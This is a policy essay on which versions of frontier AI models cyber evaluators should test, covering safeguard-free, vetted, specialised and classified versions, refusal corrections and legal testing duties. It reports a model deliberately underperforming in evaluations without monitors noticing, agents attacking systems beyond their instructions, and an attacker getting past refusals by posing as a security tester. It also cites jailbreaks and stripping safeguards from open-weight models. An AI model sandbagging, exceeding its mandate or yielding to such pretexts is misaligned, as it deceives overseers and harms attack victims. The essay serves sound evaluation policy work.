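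The head of NATO's communications agency, Dylan Browne, plans to use the agency's data on costs and usage to "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. A second supplier would help if the first raised its prices or had an outage, but it would help much less if the US government restricted access and both suppliers were American. On the same day that Lutnick eased the ban on Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limiting it to partners whose details it had shared with officials.

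Domestic models would reduce that dependence. In June the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would support AI research, especially in cybersecurity, expand data centres and steer public buyers towards European cloud companies. Britain has set up a fund for its own AI firms. Solicitors Journal doubts that the EU can create a thriving industry through laws and subsidies this late. France already has a large-model developer, Mistral, and Canada has Cohere, but how much a national supplier helps a cyber agency depends on how well its models can do the agency's work.

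The disadvantage of using an older model depends on the task. A defender scanning old code for common mistakes can probably do a lot with last year's model. At the frontier, a few months can make a large difference, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range showed. An ally could keep an open-weight model on its own computers in case it loses access to American models, though the open-weight model would do worse on the hardest problems.

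An interruption is also worse for an attacker than for a defender. If an agency loses its model for three weeks in the middle of a code review, it can finish the review late. An intelligence service that has an agent inside a foreign network may not be able to wait, because the target could find the intrusion or close the way in. A service with experienced staff could continue by hand, but one that couldn't have run the operation without the model would have to abandon it or risk leaving its tools where the target might find them.

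Anthropic is considering Australia as one of a handful of countries for a second set of data centres for training its models, according to Head Topics. Wroe favours this as a way to spread risk among trusted countries. Hosting them would give the Australian government some influence over Anthropic, which it now has little power to pressure. But Anthropic would remain an American company, and US export law would still apply to the models it trained in Australia.

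## Which model versions should cyber assessments examine?

In June 2026 an evaluator could have tested one Anthropic model under two names and reported very different abilities. ExploitBench measures how close a model gets to taking control of a browser's code engine through known flaws. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available credit. Fable 5 has the same weights, but its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Flagged requests usually go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 40%. Anthropic published no cyber results for Fable 5 because it performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8.

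A test of the public product would therefore have found about half the ability that approved customers already had. The gap also varies by task, so evaluators can't estimate the underlying ability by applying one standard correction to public scores. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws from a description, the gap was only 5.7 percentage points (83.8% against 78.1%), because Opus 4.8 was already good at that task.

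The lower figure is a fair measure of what an ordinary subscriber can do with Fable 5, but a misleading guide to what the NSA or an allied cyber command can do. Assessors should therefore decide whose capability they are assessing before they choose which version to examine.

### Five things an evaluator could test

The public version is the one anyone can sign up for, with every safeguard in place, but its restrictions vary by account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers high-risk, which rules out most of the dual-use work it normally allows. An evaluator who sends hundreds of attack requests from one account might trigger that boundary and measure a version of the model that few customers use.

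A vetted-user version is usually the same model with some safeguards relaxed for people the developer has checked. Ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw, while Astra through Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For red-team work, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But Astra through Daybreak Blue completed only 3.5% of OpenAI's set of advanced offensive requests. A vetted version can therefore be almost unrestricted for one kind of work and almost as restricted as the public version for another, and a single average would hide that difference.

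A cyber-specialised model has had extra training, so it can differ from the general model in skill as well as willingness. GPT-6 Cyber differs from Astra in both.

Classified government versions run on secret networks under their own contracts, and no outsider has published a cyber test of one. Anthropic claimed that Claude Gov received the same safety testing as its other models but gave no scores. In its June system card, Anthropic concedes that its "limited visibility into government use" makes it harder to test in realistic enough conditions before deployment. The passage is about whether an adversary could plant hidden behaviour in a model, but the same limitation would affect a cyber test.

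Finally, a developer can remove safeguards from a model for testing in two ways. It can switch off the classifiers and leave the trained refusals in place, or it can supply a helpful-only version, which was never trained to refuse. Anthropic's cyber figures come from Mythos 5 "with safeguards off", which seems to mean that the classifiers were off, since the company says the results reflect what approved customers get. For a test of online influence campaigns, Anthropic used both a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 and the fully trained model, which refused the tasks.

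A helpful-only version isn't always stronger. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only model scored slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.42. These differences may be due to chance, but they are still a reason to test both versions and report the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

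### Can a tester correct for refusals?

If a helpful-only version isn't available, a tester can try to adjust the score for refusals and incomplete answers. Astra scored 63.3% on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal or incomplete safe answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra therefore got 38 questions right and 6 wrong, and refused or gave incomplete answers to the other 16.

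SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves out the questions a model refuses. On this test, that would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI's warning level for the test is the expert baseline of 80%, which is above the raw score but below both adjusted scores.

These corrections work fairly well for separate questions but badly for a long attack. If a model refuses at step 3 of a 32-step intrusion, the tester learns nothing about the remaining 29 steps. Counting the refusal as a success would credit the model with steps it never attempted, while excluding the run would discard most of the evidence. Cyber evaluators therefore need a version that doesn't refuse, or a person who does the refused step by hand so the model can continue.

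### Who has which version

The table matches each actor to the versions it probably has. The entries for criminals and hostile states are partly inferred, since neither group discloses which tools it uses.

| Actor | Versions it probably has | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | Public versions; open-weight models | The public version under determined attempts to get round its safeguards; the best open-weight model with its refusals removed |
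| Hostile states | The same, plus their own models and possibly stolen weights | The versions above; any domestic model evaluators can get; a leading US model without safeguards, to represent a stolen copy |
| US military and intelligence agencies | Classified versions; restricted models such as Mythos; open-weight models they adapt themselves | The classified version, or a version without safeguards in the hands of expert operators |
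| Allied cyber agencies | Vetted-user versions and perhaps specialised models, so far announced for defence; any classified versions are not public | The vetted or specialised version under the terms they have |
| Companies that defend networks | Vetted-user versions; specialised models for some | The same version, on defensive tasks |

Open-weight models may matter more to criminals than the public versions of closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that their safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

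This lag gives a rough idea of when capabilities now limited to governments and vetted users will reach everyone. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC, citing a lag of four to six months, expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027. But AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A joint British and American assessment in July found that Kimi K3, another open model, trailed the leading US closed models.

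Assessing the threat from hostile states requires a wider range of tests, because those states can misuse a public version too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its commercial coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies, and the attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The operators had passed off the attacks as legitimate security testing.

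The estimate is Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical detail for others to check it. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, which limited what the group gained. Even so, a state with its own hackers apparently thought a public American model was worth using despite the safeguards and the risk of exposure.

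If an evaluator had asked the public version directly for help with an intrusion, it would probably have refused. A test of what a hostile state can do with that version therefore has to include people who lie to the model and keep trying when it refuses. The campaign also shows why the assessment should cover monitoring. Anthropic detected the activity and banned the accounts, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It could not have banned the attackers this way if they had been running a stolen copy of the weights.

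### What developers and institutes test now

In its June system card, Anthropic uses Mythos 5 to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable 5 to measure what an ordinary user would experience, and it labels which version it used. All the cyber capability results are for Mythos 5. Separate tests measure how well Fable 5's safeguards hold up. AISI contributed to both the capability and safeguard tests. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Within days, it faced a government order over a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found.

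This division is sensible because readers can see the ability and the protection separately. We learn less from it about Claude Gov, which has its own training and terms.

OpenAI warns that its evaluations give a lower bound, and that longer runs, further training or different supporting software could reveal more capability. The company reports helpful-only results for its most demanding biology tests, but in describing the individual cyber benchmarks it doesn't specify which safeguards were active. Those safeguards can't have matched the public product's, because Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to build exploits, while ordinary users got a proof of concept 2.4% of the time. OpenAI presumably tested a more permissive version, and the card would be more useful if the company had specified how permissive it was.

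OpenAI's expert-led tests are closer to what an intelligence service might attempt. Its staff gave Astra a widely used browser and told it to find unknown flaws and compromise it. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the released version. It also started with an ordinary user's privileges on a hardened operating system and took control of the system within 12 hours. Both targets were in a laboratory, with nobody defending them.

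AISI tests models' capabilities with safeguards disabled, tests the safeguards themselves, and evaluates open-weight models. So its published work covers most of the versions in the table, but it has published nothing on a classified version.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, does similar work but publishes less of it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. In April,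 CAISI was reportedly already testing Mythos Preview, while the agency that defends civilian networks still had no access, according to Axios.

The centre appears to have since changed its name. An October release from the NSA (2026) refers to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's own Super Intelligence Security Center.

The NSA now has the largest formal role in classified testing. An executive order of June 2026 requires it to develop a secret benchmark for models' advanced cyber abilities. After consulting other officials, the agency's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The order asks the developers of those models for 30 days of access before release. Companies can decline, but Breaking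 Defense points out that they can't opt out of the benchmark assessment.

Little else about the process is public. The White House announced no agreements with developers in August and did not disclose how agencies would evaluate the models (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Later that month, a senior official wanted the NSA to have access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

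The NSA is well placed to test a model because it knows what a real operation needs and has tools that no public evaluator can use. But it is also a potential user, and thirty days of early access for testing would let it learn what the model might add to its own operations. There is no public evidence that it has used a test copy this way. Still, the agency with the best information about a model's offensive value has strong reasons to keep that information secret.

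### Is a model without safeguards a good stand-in?

Outsiders can't test a classified version, so they have to ask how closely a model without safeguards resembles it. The most important similarity is that both refuse few requests. In other respects, the model without safeguards could be weaker or stronger than the classified version.

It could be weaker than the government version because it lacks the agency's data, tools and expert operators, and any specialist training the developer gave that version.

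A model may also hide some of its ability during a test. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to do so, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. The exercise was adversarial, so it does not show that Astra does this unprompted. Removing a model's safeguards would not prevent this kind of underperformance, because the safeguards do not cause it.

The stand-in could also be stronger than the classified version. An evaluator can get a model before release, while a defence ministry may have to wait months for its own version, as the Pentagon did for ChatGPT Mil. A model one generation behind can be much less capable. Irregular uses a set of 226 problems in real software and hardware, of which Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

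A test of a helpful-only model would overstate what an agency's staff can get from their version if that version is still trained to refuse to write exploits. The classified network may also have no internet connection and fewer computers, which would rule out some of the long, parallel runs that produce the best test results.

An invented example shows how far apart the answers could be. Suppose a test version completes 40 of 100 simulated operations. If the agency's copy is one generation older, and the gap is as large as it was on Irregular's problems, it would complete about 16. If expert operators can rescue half of the 84 that fail, the agency would complete 58. The test figure of 40 is therefore too high by a factor of 2.5 if the agency has no experts, and too low by nearly a third if it has experts this good.

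Testing in a simulated setting adds another source of error. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in synthetic environments give "a limited understanding of real-world use". That warning is about cyber defence, but an attacker on a live network faces at least as many surprises.

A single score from a model without safeguards is therefore a poor estimate of any particular agency's capability. Evaluators could instead give a range by running the model once alone with standard tools and once with skilled operators and a purpose-built harness. They could also ask an agency to run a public benchmark on its classified version and disclose only whether it scored higher than the model without safeguards, lower, or about the same. This would show whether that model was a reasonable stand-in without revealing anything about the agency's targets or tools.

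### What a report should disclose

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the tester obtained it. Five items cover most of what they need.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and checkpoint, its date, and any specialist training | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share weights but not results |
| Safeguards | Which classifiers the tester switched off, whether trained refusals remained, and how often the model refused | Anthropic counted how many ExploitBench attempts Fable 5's classifiers flagged |
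| Harness | Software, tools, internet access and number of agents working together | OpenAI's browser test gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents |
| Budget | Tokens, time, turns, cost, and attempts per task | The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens |
| Human help | What people told the model or did for it during the run | OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and did not guide the research |

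AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes both the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move, so leaving out the budget can mislead readers about both. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy used a median of 73.1 million tokens. The 100-million-token limit from AISI's earlier range might have cut some of those runs short and turned successes into failures.

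Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Mythos 5's 78% and Astra's 100% on ExploitBench aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers three attempts per flaw and OpenAI's covers five. OpenAI also gives full credit for a flaw if any one attempt takes complete control. A model with a 50% chance of full success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 87.5% of cases with three attempts and in 96.9% with five. OpenAI says Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training, and in one case the model answered with a different flaw that it remembered. When the company built a version of the test from newer flaws, Astra still did much better than Sol, which is stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score.

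Human help can be hard to classify. In the browser test, the experts gave Astra no ideas, but they noticed that its first success was against a weakened build and told it to try the official release. Without them, the test would have ended with an attack that might not have worked on a real user's machine. An agency would have someone to make the same check, so the result is realistic for a state but somewhat overstates what the model can do alone.

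None of these disclosures requires the evaluator to publish an exploit or describe how the model found one.

### Why assess an ally's version at all?

Some people would object that models used by the United States and its allies don't threaten the public those governments protect. Evaluators with limited time should instead test what criminals and hostile states have, since those groups are a threat. Publishing results for allied versions could also warn foreign targets what to expect. The agencies concerned can test their own tools in secret, with better information than any outsider.

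The objection is partly right. A criminal with an open-weight model is a more immediate danger to a hospital than an allied intelligence service is, and no public report needs to include a classified model's scores on particular kinds of target. But the objection depends on a capability staying with the government that has it.

Theft is one reason to doubt this. Hacking tools leaked from US intelligence helped cause WannaCry and NotPetya, and outsiders have already gained access to Mythos through a contractor. A thief might also escape the monitoring that exposed the 2025 espionage campaign, so defenders would want to know beforehand what a stolen government version could do. The leaked tools are an imperfect precedent, because an exploit is a small file that works immediately, while a stolen frontier model would mainly help another state that could afford to run it.

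Another risk is escalation. AISI has found that models sometimes attack systems their instructions don't cover. If an allied government's AI agent was sent to copy documents but also interfered with a power company's network, the target country might reasonably see the interference as preparation for sabotage. The agency's own tests might reveal this risk, but diplomats and legislators who never see those tests can't weigh it when they set the rules.

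Planning seems to me the most convincing reason to test government versions, and it applies even without a theft or an accident. If open-weight models keep following closed ones by four to seven months, a test of today's government-grade model forecasts what criminals will have next year. A water company can use that forecast to decide whether to replace old equipment. A test of the public version would lead the company to underestimate the threat, because safeguards lower that version's score and users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model.

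The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written about the June executive order, argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". For cyber capability, a public test of a leading model without safeguards would give defenders most of the evidence they need. Governments could share the classified version's results only with the legislators who oversee the agency.

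### Who has a duty to test?

The main AI laws leave national security largely to governments. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers ordinary commercial models, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model with systemic risk to European businesses must evaluate it under Article 55, including through adversarial testing. The Act doesn't require this testing for a system that only an army uses.

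Article 2(3) may not exempt the model inside such a system, because the article refers to AI systems and the testing duty applies to models. A specially trained military model might still count as a general-purpose model if its developer put it on the European market. But a model that the developer supplies only to the Pentagon never reaches that market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model. The risks include very destructive cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and developers may withhold details to protect national security. Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect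 on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves a similar gap.

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't require developers to submit anything. It begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", which helps explain the voluntary design. The NSA must maintain its benchmark, but the order mainly covers models that companies plan to release. A version built for one agency might never have a public release date from which to count back 30 days.

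Military rules fill only part of the gap. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires rigorous testing but excludes cyber capabilities. Most European allies have ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires a state to review whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. A cyber command might argue that a language model is a tool for making weapons, not a weapon. Even if the command accepted the duty to conduct a review, the review would concern legality, and states rarely publish the results.

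In practice, whether a classified version must be tested depends on the agency's rules and its contract with the developer. The 2025 prototype agreements already called for four companies to forecast the dangers of their future models. A contract could go further and require cyber tests of the exact version the agency receives, repeated after each update, with the results given to an inspector who works for neither party.
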